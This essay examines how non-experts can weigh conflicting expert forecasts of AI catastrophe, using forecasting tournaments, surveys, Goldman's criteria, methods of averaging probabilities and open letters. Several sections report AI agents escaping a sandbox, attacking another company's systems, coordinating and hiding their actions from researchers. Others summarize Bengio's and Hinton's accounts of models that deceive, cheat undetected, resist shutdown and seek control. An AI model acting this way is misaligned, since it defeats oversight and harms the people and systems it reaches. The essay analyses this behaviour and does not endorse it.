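Between the mid-1980s and 2003, Philip Tetlock ran the classic study of expert prediction, published as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events, such as whether a country's government would change or its economy would grow faster. The experts beat a group of undergraduates, but they did no better in their own specialties than well-informed people from other fields. Simple rules, such as assuming that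 recent trends would continue, beat nearly all the experts. Those who appeared most often in the media tended to do worse.

Tetlock later found that some people, whom he called superforecasters, are consistently good at forecasting questions that resolve within about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared 80 superforecasters with 89 experts in fields related to catastrophic risks. The tournament ran from June to October 2022. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, with rewards both for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

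According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, by the end of the tournament the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. These forecasts are dated, since the participants stopped forecasting about a month before ChatGPT came out, but they remain useful because enough time has passed to check some of the tournament's other forecasts.

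The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scored the first 38 questions, out of 172, to have known answers. Four of them were about AI, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
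| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better all four times, by a factor of between 2.2 and 3.7. The four results were not independent, because language models in general improved faster than people expected, and that one surprise affected all four scores. Multiplying the factors, which gives about 65, would therefore overstate the evidence that the experts understood AI better. It is safer to count the table as a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 2 to 4 in the experts' favor.

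The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which covered topics including renewable energy and bioweapons. Both were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public but no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, much as in Tetlock's study. Both were also too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so the participants did not underestimate all technology.

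The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy so far and their estimates of long-term risk. If the most accurate forecasters had agreed about those risks, a listener could have adopted their estimate. A superforecaster whose 0.38% estimate of the risk of extinction depended on slow progress in AI should reconsider it, but the accuracy scores don't identify whose estimate is best.

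The institute now runs a continuing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's estimates from May and June 2026. The experts put the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The 2100 figure is well below the 12% from 2022, but the panel has different members and the question is worded differently, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The experts in 2022 worked on catastrophic risks, and many had presumably chosen that work because they already took the risks seriously.

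In September 2026 the institute also began publishing forecasts by four leading AI models. Their median forecast for the same kind of catastrophe by 2050 was 6%, with individual models ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. One AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July. But the benchmark can only score questions whose answers can be checked, so the models' forecasting skill, like that of people, is untested on extinction.

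### Do the unworried know less?

People who worry about AI risk often suspect that researchers who don't worry have never looked into it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found some support for this. Field sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated how well they knew several ideas from machine learning and several from AI safety, and how far they agreed with statements about the risk.

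Many respondents knew little about the safety ideas. Only 21% knew fairly well or better the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew less were also less worried. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," compared with 41% of the others.

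The relationship was weak, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it statistically accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief (the correlation squared).

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. If so, learning the arguments should make people more worried. His survey tested this by randomly assigning respondents to read one of four passages. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between the passages were not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against his explanation, because only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per passage, and five minutes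 of reading teaches people little about a field.

The opposite explanation is that worried people learn the vocabulary. Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported Field's survey. People generally apply for such a fellowship because they are already concerned, and they then hear the terms every day. The published averages suggest that only seven or eight safety researchers answered these questions. But they disagreed so strongly with the claim that the risks are overstated (an average of 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics) that they could account for much of a correlation as small as −0.23. Recalculating the correlation without them would be an easy check.

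Both explanations could be partly true, and a single survey can't separate them. A study would have to measure people's concern before they encountered the ideas and again a year or two later. Even a finding that learning the ideas raises concern would need careful interpretation, since people who know a lot of theology are also more likely to believe in God, and atheists don't usually accept this as evidence that God exists. In Goldman's terms, Field measured knowledge of what people have argued about the danger. Skeptics could also cite the survey's finding that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the machine learning ideas than the others were.

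In *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, an open letter of October 2026 to researchers at AI companies, Yoshua Bengio (2026) recalls that for a long time he heard colleagues say they were building something unsafe, and minimized what they said. He blames motivated reasoning, saying that he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. If he is right about himself, neither his expertise nor the arguments he heard convinced him until ChatGPT did something he hadn't expected a machine to do so soon.

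### What insiders can see

Bengio thinks the public should listen carefully to people inside AI companies. After Coxon resigned, Bengio said that scientists at these companies have a unique view of the most advanced models and often notice risks months before the public gets access. The remark appears in *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* ("Will AI Really Destroy Humanity?"), where 董 summarizes CNBC's reporting in Chinese.

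He is clearly right about the head start, which Anthropic's staff had with Mythos. In November, Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models could be safely released (Parekh, 2026, *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*). Outsiders cannot examine those models. Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, treat this secrecy as a danger in its own right. While it lasts, employees are almost the only people who can see what the newest systems do.

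Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but thinks their jobs make them worse guides to the future. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the recent break-in by an OpenAI model. Ball says he could have made up that story without any inside knowledge. He also complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he had arrived at his 10%, which "seems plucked out of thin air." Ball is just as hard on optimists. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind and another Nobel laureate, predicts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Ball says such predictions leave people who actually develop drugs staring into the distance.

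These are good examples of experts speaking outside their fields. Coxon and Hubinger were talking about how humanity might end, and Hassabis about medicine. They don't show that insiders are less reliable than other people about AI itself. To show that, someone would have to compare the two groups' predictions. According to the headline material on Ball's article, most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. But most predictions by outsiders have been wrong too, and outsiders have recently done worse at predicting the speed of progress.

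Bengio's confession better supports Ball's suspicion that building a technology distorts judgment about it, but the distortion made Bengio less worried. Listeners who discount insiders for this reason should be most careful with those who say there is nothing to fear, since that is the most comfortable belief for someone who builds AI.

Marcus's approach is more useful because he judges Coxon's claims one at a time, which he complains the media rarely do. Coxon could see that colleagues were afraid, though Marcus presumes that not all of them were. Coxon was also in a fair position to say how quickly the models were improving. But his claim that the models might kill everyone by 2030 was a guess about weapons, governments and human resilience, and his job gave him no special knowledge of those.

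The same standard applies to Marcus. He is a cognitive scientist who knows a lot about the failures of language models, and his evidence there deserves attention. When he says that the people who fear extinction know nothing about how war works, he may well be right, but he isn't a military historian either. He is confident that humanity would survive, but that is also a guess from outside the relevant fields, so listeners have to judge it by the reasons he gives.

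### What a track record can prove

A layperson who can't follow experts' reasoning can sometimes still check their results. Goldman thinks experts' past success may be the best evidence a novice can get. In his example, hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone outside there that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, laypeople can conclude that the astronomer has knowledge they lack.

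Predictions about AI's abilities become checkable in the same way, and two that failed came from people who disagree about the risk. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is worried about AI risk and argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he scores his own forecasts along with other people's. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. Marcus, who is unworried about extinction, had dismissed as "pure fantasy" a prediction by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt that AI would soon do this sort of thing. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, and that in September it seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are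 among the most famous in mathematics.

Todd's error is easier to assess because he gave a number. Events that a good forecaster puts at 7% should happen about one time in fourteen, so a single miss doesn't prove that Todd is a bad forecaster. It does count against him, by a factor of about seven, compared with someone who had said 50%. Marcus gave no number, so nobody can calculate how wrong "pure fantasy" was. Most specialists did no better. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent had not expected such a result until about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

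Todd and Marcus disagree about extinction, but both underestimated how good AI would be at mathematics. This is a reason to trust each of them a little less about the speed of progress. It affects their views on extinction only where those views depend on speed. Marcus concedes that superintelligent machines will presumably exist eventually, and his main argument is that nobody has explained how they would kill everyone. The mathematical results don't affect that argument, though such machines may arrive sooner than he expected.

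Even a complete and accurate set of track records can mislead people who rely on it too heavily. In *Track Records*, Huang built a computer model of a scientific community whose members try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each member tosses the coin and sees everyone else's record of predictions. In one version, members also move their estimates toward those of the people with the best records. The community was less accurate in that version than when everyone relied on their own tosses, and worse at recognizing its best members. The members had settled too early on the opinions of a few people, some of whom had just been lucky at the start. The model is very simple, but something similar could happen if AI researchers defer to Hinton on extinction because he was right about neural networks when most of the field had given up on them.

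The heads of AI companies have predicted the pace of AI progress better than their critics usually acknowledge. Todd found that over the previous 18 months, superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. Someone who expected what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. These leaders have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and they also had the head start that Bengio describes.

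One of the most accurate forecasts came from people worried about AI's dangers. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025 after he left OpenAI, described extremely rapid progress, and Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast. By September 2026 the largest AI company was earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year, well above the scenario's $38 billion. This record is a good reason to take Kokotajlo seriously about how capable AI will be next year. The scenario has two endings, and in one of them AI kills nearly everyone. Which ending comes true depends on what goals such systems would have and whether anyone could stop them, and neither he nor anyone else has a forecasting record on those questions.

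## When leading researchers disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. In 2026 Hinton and Bengio repeatedly said this technology could be catastrophic for humanity, while LeCun said he wasn't worried about extinction at all, so a listener who wants to follow the experts has to choose between them.

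### What the three said in 2026

*'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Hinton defended his estimate of a 10% to 20% risk that AI will exterminate the human race within a few decades. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he imagines telling an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is getting rid of people, while a smarter one would realize that whoever gave the order wanted a better world for people to live in.

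This only partly reassures Hinton. A system with almost any goal may work out that it needs to keep running and take control to achieve that goal. He thinks more intelligence might make people safer if the system's main goal were their well-being, but at present its main goal is whatever people give it.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in September that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10% to 20% figure was "not grounded on science." According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) ("Hinton Hits Back at Jensen Huang"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he added that a number doesn't become scientific just because a scientist says it. That is a fair objection to an appeal to authority, and Hinton partly conceded it. He replied that he was only pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing.

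Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate of the risk, that 1% would be silly, and that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, as 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) ("'AI Godfather' Hinton") reports. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is hard to see how he can rule out 1%. The BBC had asked about the next ten years, but in July 2025 he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). His figures are probably best read as a way of saying that he is very worried.

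Bengio describes a mechanism in a blog post of September 11, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, he explains, then train it by trial and error, making rewarded behavior more likely. The resulting system behaves as if it were pursuing whatever the training rewarded. (He says that words like "seek" are shorthand, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight.) As the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, such a system may also try to stay in operation and gain control, although nobody told it to.

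A larger model trained for longer is better at finding actions that achieve its goals, so Bengio expects misbehavior to become more severe unless developers change how they train their most advanced models. 董 reports that he also suspects developers' attempts to correct bad behavior may only be hiding it, by rewarding models that cheat without getting caught.

LeCun thinks that many of the risks are overblown and that people who work on AI safety "usually have an agenda to push." He is questioning their motives, but he has also given a reason to doubt the risks. In Scientific American in 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek to dominate one another because evolution gave them that drive. Machines did not evolve, they argued, so they would not have the drive unless someone built it in.

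### Three explanations of one break-in

The three also disagree about past events. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Their task had been to work out how to exploit a software flaw. They learned to collaborate and hid what they had done from the human researchers.

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do," but their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to keep them away from outside systems, were "leaky and horribly designed." He called the incidents totally preventable and said many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

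Hinton sees a prediction coming true. He says that a few years ago, people thought rogue AI agents that learn to talk to each other were just science fiction. Bengio thinks the agents' behavior came from their training. He stresses that they tried to avoid detection and coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. According to 董, he also said that recent incidents show AI planning over days or weeks, and that the danger will grow if AI gets better at this.

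LeCun and Bengio could both be right, because a leaky sandbox explains how the agents got out and Bengio's account of training explains why they tried. LeCun's remark is also close to Hinton's complaint that an AI mainly tries to achieve whatever goal people give it. LeCun finds this reassuring because people can give better instructions and build better sandboxes, while Hinton is alarmed that an AI may achieve the goal in a way nobody wanted.

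Future incidents could help show which explanation is right. If bad sandboxes were the whole problem, competent engineers should be able to end the break-ins. If Bengio is right, more capable agents will keep trying to get out even when the sandbox holds, and they will get better at it. In September OpenAI disclosed further hacks, some of which took place after it had added safeguards. This fits Bengio's explanation slightly better, though LeCun could reply that the new safeguards were badly designed too. Data on how often agents try to escape from a well-built sandbox would be more useful than a count of successful escapes from poor ones.

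Quoting Hinton, Bengio or LeCun alone doesn't settle the matter. Writers could probably find a Turing Award winner to quote on either side whether or not the danger was real, so a reader learns almost nothing about the danger from one such quotation. A listener who doubles his odds because of Hinton and halves them because of LeCun ends up with the odds he started with. Bengio's opinion should change those odds only to the extent that it adds something to Hinton's.

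### How an outsider might choose

Goldman calls this situation the novice/two-expert problem. Two apparent experts contradict each other, and a layperson with no opinion on the subject, or none he trusts, has to decide which of them to believe. Socrates raises a similar problem in one of Plato's dialogues, where he wonders whether an ordinary man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman is less pessimistic, and compares the layperson to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out which witness was there and which has poor eyesight. He lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

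Arguments are the most direct evidence, but Goldman points out that many of an expert's premises are esoteric, meaning that an outsider can't check them. Bengio's claim that trial-and-error training will make more capable systems seek control is esoteric. Outsiders can check other premises. Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that the agents acted "against instructions," which contradicts LeCun's statement that they did exactly what they had been asked to do. Someone who can read the instructions can settle that without knowing how to train a neural network. LeCun's description fits the hacking, because the task was to exploit a flaw, but it fits the concealment only if someone told the agents to hide what they did.

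A layperson who can't judge the premises can still notice whether the experts answer each other. If one expert has a reply to each of the other's points and the other has none, Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. Bengio does fairly well by this test. In his post, he answers the argument that machines lack an evolved drive to dominate by explaining how a system could come to seek control without one, and he accepts that cybersecurity matters too. In his 2026 interview, LeCun explains the escape but doesn't say why agents that were merely following orders would cover their tracks. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Bengio was writing a long essay and LeCun was talking to a reporter.

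How much other experts agree depends on the question. The three Turing laureates divide two to one on extinction. Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, supports LeCun on the cause of the summer's incidents, which Gomez blamed on weak containment rather than any inner drive toward autonomy. But Gomez also called these models the most powerful cyberweapons ever created, so he seems to have some concerns. Goldman also warns that people in the same field often influence one another, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than it appears. LeCun once worked in Hinton's laboratory, and all three laureates have known one another's work for decades.

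Credentials don't settle this disagreement. Goldman treats a degree or professional qualification as a form of agreement among established authorities that the holder has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. The Turing Award that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared certifies this about all three, and Hinton's Nobel Prize rewards the same line of work.

Bengio and LeCun have surprisingly similar interests at stake. Bengio thinks the industry trains its models in the wrong way, and he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build AI that is safe by design. It has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LeCun thinks the industry builds the wrong kind of model, and his company, AMI Labs, is pursuing a different kind. Hinton has left Google and runs no comparable organization,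 so judged by interests alone, he is slightly more credible.

Goldman also mentions a bias that is harder to see, in which a whole field exaggerates its results to win money and attention. AI researchers may well do this, but it would affect all three men, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

None of the three has a track record of predicting catastrophes, and all of them have been wrong about AI's abilities. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, and testing contradicted LeCun's dismissal of Mythos.

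These tests slightly favor the worried side, mainly because of the arguments. The main objection to the procedure is that another layperson could go through the same evidence and reach a different result. People who already find extinction absurd will tend to think that LeCun is plain-spoken and Bengio is evasive, and people who already fear it will tend to think the reverse. Goldman himself says that quick, smooth answers can make a skilled debater look better informed than he is, and that a juror cannot look up an expert witness's record. He calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed."

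The objection is a good reason to put little weight on the result, but it doesn't justify choosing whom to believe by fame instead. A layperson who can't judge arguments or interests is no better at judging what a prize proves. The tests at least raise questions that can be answered, such as what instructions the agents had.

### Experts who changed their minds

Hinton and Bengio have not always been worried. In 2023 Hinton told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people. Bengio writes in his open letter that until ChatGPT came out, he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and other people would fix it in time.

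A change of mind is usually better evidence than an opinion someone has always held. Both men had spent their careers building this technology and had strong personal reasons to think it was safe, so it presumably took something substantial to change their minds. Suppose a researcher in their position has a 30% chance of becoming worried if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. The change then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a listener's probability that the danger is real from 10% to 25%.

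By the same reasoning, a researcher's staying calm is evidence of safety. The probability of staying calm is 0.7 if the danger is real and 0.9 if it is not, a ratio of about 0.78. LeCun also saw ChatGPT and didn't change his mind, but this is weaker evidence than a conversion because, on these figures, most researchers would stay calm in either case.

Hinton's and Bengio's conversions should count as one, with a single ratio of 3, because the same few months of progress in language models moved both men. If one misread that progress, the other may have misread it in the same way. Multiplying that 3 by LeCun's 0.78 gives about 2.3, which raises the listener's estimate from 10% to about 21%. These inputs are guesses. Adding the two men's present warnings as further evidence would count the same evidence twice, because the warnings result from the conversions.

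A more serious limit is that the evidence that changed these researchers' minds was largely public, and anyone who has used a chatbot has seen some of it. A listener who has already taken account of how quickly AI is improving would count much of that evidence twice by also treating the researchers' change of mind as new evidence. Hinton's 2023 remark was also about how intelligent the systems would become, while LeCun mainly disagrees with him about whether intelligent systems would want to take control, which nothing that happened in 2023 tested.

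### What keeps the two sides apart

If experts disagree because they haven't listened to each other, a long conversation should help. The Forecasting Research Institute arranged one in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its 2022 forecasting tournament. The conversation used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what they disagree about and what would change their minds.

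The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes 22 participants. The concerned group, all specialists in the subject, gave a median estimate of 20% for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The skeptics, mainly superforecasters, gave a median of 0.12%. The participants exchanged arguments and looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

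Neither group moved much toward the other. One of the best cruxes, or questions whose answers could narrow the disagreement, was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer to a top crux would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap. So even a very informative event within a few years would probably leave the two groups far apart.

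So ignorance of the other side's case doesn't explain the disagreement well, and neither does a difference in values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used software to extract the main arguments from interviews with prominent optimists and pessimists on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that the two sides differ mostly in their forecasts and their theories of cause and effect. Hinton and LeCun fit this pattern. Neither wants humanity to die out, but they disagree about what a very capable machine with a goal would do.

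The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also calls this result surprising. Part of the dispute is about how soon things could go wrong. Someone who cites the skeptics' 0.12% as proof that AI is harmless leaves out their 30% estimate for the next thousand years.

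The study was small, and the skeptics were mostly generalists, so it can't show what would happen if LeCun and Hinton spent two months in the same exercise. It also ended in May 2023, before most of the progress that made AI agents capable of the 2026 break-ins.

### Splitting the difference

Philosophers disagree about what equally qualified people should do when they reach different conclusions. David Christensen gives the example of two friends, equally reliable in the past, who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their answer. Adam Elga also holds that each should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, and that neither should trust the other less merely because they disagree.

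Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the evidence itself. If one friend has added correctly and the other has not, the one who added correctly may be entitled to adjust their view less. Kelly may be right, but his point is little help to a layperson who can't tell whether Hinton or LeCun has reasoned well. Elga's advice is also harder to apply to their disagreement than to the restaurant bill. He notes that in messy disputes people often disagree about so many related questions that neither regards the other as an equal.

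Suppose a listener trusts both sides equally and wants a single figure. He rounds the skeptics' estimate to 0.1% and uses 20% for the concerned group. The obvious method is to add the two and divide by two, which gives about 10%.

Another method is to average the logarithms of the odds. This amounts to multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. The odds for 0.1% are 0.001 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.001, and the odds for 20% are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25:

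√(0.001 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0158

Odds of 0.0158 to 1 are a probability of about 1.6%. Both methods treat the two estimates equally, and the answers differ by a factor of more than six. The gap widens as the lower estimate shrinks:

| Lower estimate (the other is 20%) | Plain average | Average of the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 10.05% | 1.6% |
| One in a million | 10% | 0.05% |
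| Zero | 10% | Zero |

Whether the skeptic says one in a thousand or one in a million hardly changes the plain average but greatly changes the log-odds average, although few people could explain why they chose one of those numbers over the other. If one skeptic says exactly zero and a hundred other experts say 20%, the log-odds average is zero, while the plain average is 19.8%. LeCun's "zero concerns" describes his state of mind, so it should not be treated as a probability of zero.

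Whether to average the experts' probabilities or their log odds depends on why the experts differ. If a listener thinks one side has the right theory but can't tell which, the plain average of the probabilities is correct. For example, if he gives a 50% chance to a theory that puts the risk at 20% and a 50% chance to one that puts it at 0.1%, the total risk is about 10%. If he thinks instead that both sides are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, and that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, averaging the log odds makes more sense. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues found that a method based on log odds beat the plain average on geopolitical forecasts, but the answers to those questions soon became known.

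The collaboration and the podcast study suggest that the two sides of the AI debate have different theories, which favors the plain average. That argument isn't decisive, since people with different theories also make noisy estimates. A government that would accept an expensive safety rule only if the risk was above 5% would accept it under the plain average, which gives 10%, and reject it under the log-odds average, which gives 1.6%. The choice of method matters more than a modest preference between the experts. If the listener applied Goldman's tests and gave the worried side 60% of the weight and the skeptics 40%, the plain average would rise only to 12% and the log-odds average to 2.7%.

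Neither figure is negligible. At 1.6%, Hinton's bus would crash about once in 64 trips, and most people would still refuse to get on it. Experts would probably disagree about a technology that doesn't exist yet whether or not it was dangerous, so their disagreement is little evidence either way. It leaves the listener too uncertain to be nearly sure that nothing will happen, yet people often say "experts disagree" as though it meant the risk was small enough to ignore.

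Suppose either LeCun's side is right that there is no risk, or Hinton's side is right that the risk is 20%. A listener would have to be 99.5% sure that LeCun's side is right to lower his own estimate to 0.1%. He would need a very good argument to be that sure, and the disagreement alone doesn't give him one. The disagreement also doesn't justify adopting the highest figure to be safe. He would have to be 75% sure that Hinton's side is right to reach even 15%, and that would take an argument too.

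## Open letters and surveys: when more names add evidence

Campaigners publish open letters partly in the hope that a thousand signatures can settle whether AI is dangerous when one Turing Award winner can't, and journalists quote surveys of AI researchers for much the same reason. How much evidence the extra names add depends mainly on whether these people would have agreed with one another even if they were wrong.

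### What a second opinion adds

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but a listener who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing the followers.

The proof uses likelihood ratios. Call the claim H and the experts X and Y. If a listener knows only that X believes H, the ratio is

P(X believes H | H is true) ÷ P(X believes H | H is false)

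If he learns that Y believes H as well, he needs the probability of both beliefs together. That is the probability that X believes H, times the probability that Y does given that X does. So the old ratio gets multiplied by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

This fraction measures all the evidence Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, he agrees whether or not H is true, so the fraction is 1 ÷ 1 and the ratio doesn't change. The same happens if he agrees with X 80% of the time in either case, because 0.8 ÷ 0.8 is also 1. Y adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. This could be so if he ran his own experiment, or if he examined X's reasons and was ready to reject bad ones.

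Suppose twenty people warn of AI risk and each warning has a weak likelihood ratio of 1.1. If the twenty are conditionally independent, meaning that only the truth links their opinions, their ratios multiply to 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. A listener who started at 10% should move to 43%. If nineteen of them are repeating the twentieth, the combined ratio is still 1.1 and the listener's belief should barely change.

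Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about copied opinions is not generally true and that his formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption, and gives a qualified defense of going by the numbers. One reason to think he has a point is that people choose whom to copy. Suppose a listener thinks X is equally likely to be a good expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. X is then 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely to endorse H if it is true as if it is false. Y has never looked into H, but he has worked with X, and he repeats X's opinions with probability 0.8 if X is good and 0.4 if X is poor. If Y repeats X's endorsement, the ratio for the two opinions together rises to 0.46 ÷ 0.14, or about 3.3.

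Y's choice to copy X is evidence that X is worth copying, so Y's agreement adds something. Goldman's algebra still holds, since Y is now more likely to agree with X when X is right. But a listener can't assume that a borrowed opinion is worthless. A researcher who signs a letter because Hinton signed it may be vouching for Hinton, though that helps little if the listener already knows how reliable Hinton's judgment is.

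### How many opinions are in a thousand names

Most signatories are neither strangers to one another nor clones. Statisticians have a formula for the cases in between:

effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The effective number of independent opinions is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), where n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between their errors. If their errors are unrelated, r is 0, and if they all make the same ones, r is 1. With 1,000 names and an r of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 10. Ten thousand names would also give about 10, because the effective number can't exceed 1 ÷ r.

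The formula assumes that each person gives a numerical estimate, that the estimates are equally noisy, and that the listener takes a plain average. The average of the 1,000 estimates is then about as precise as the average of ten unrelated ones. The formula leaves out any bias that everyone shares, which averaging can't remove, however many people there are. A signature isn't a numerical estimate, and nobody has measured r for people who sign letters about AI, so the 10 is only an illustration.

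It is still a better guide than counting names. Ten independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would have a combined ratio of about 2.6, enough to raise a listener's probability from 10% to 22%. A thousand would have a combined ratio 42 digits long, and nobody should be that certain because of a thousand people who each know almost nothing.

### Three open letters

People often cite three statements as evidence of what experts think about AI:

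| Statement | What the signers endorsed | Some of the signers |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction (May 2023) | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Superintelligence (October 2025) | Nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support | Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, political strategist Steve Bannon, Prince Harry |
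| Anthropic (November 2026) | Anthropic is not a safe AI company, and people must reject its attempt to amass power | Nate Soares, Gary Marcus, Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker |

The 2023 sentence is about priorities and gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50%. LeCun did not sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four of Anthropic's leaders among the signers: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. They have worked together for years, so their four names are much weaker evidence than four separate opinions.

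The Future of Life Institute organized the 2025 statement and let anyone sign it online. More than 100,000 people signed, though the heads of the leading AI companies were not among them. That count mostly measures how far the campaign reached. Prince Harry presumably learned about superintelligence from people like Hinton and Bengio, whose names were already on the list, so his signature adds little evidence about the risk. It does show that a ban appeals to people outside the field, which matters to a politician deciding whether to support one.

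*The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) is the easiest to misuse. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it, and of using its safety reputation to court investors. The statement does not say that AI is likely to kill everyone. Soares co-wrote a book arguing that it will, and Marcus thinks that forecast is absurd, but both signed, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many signers believe the forecast.

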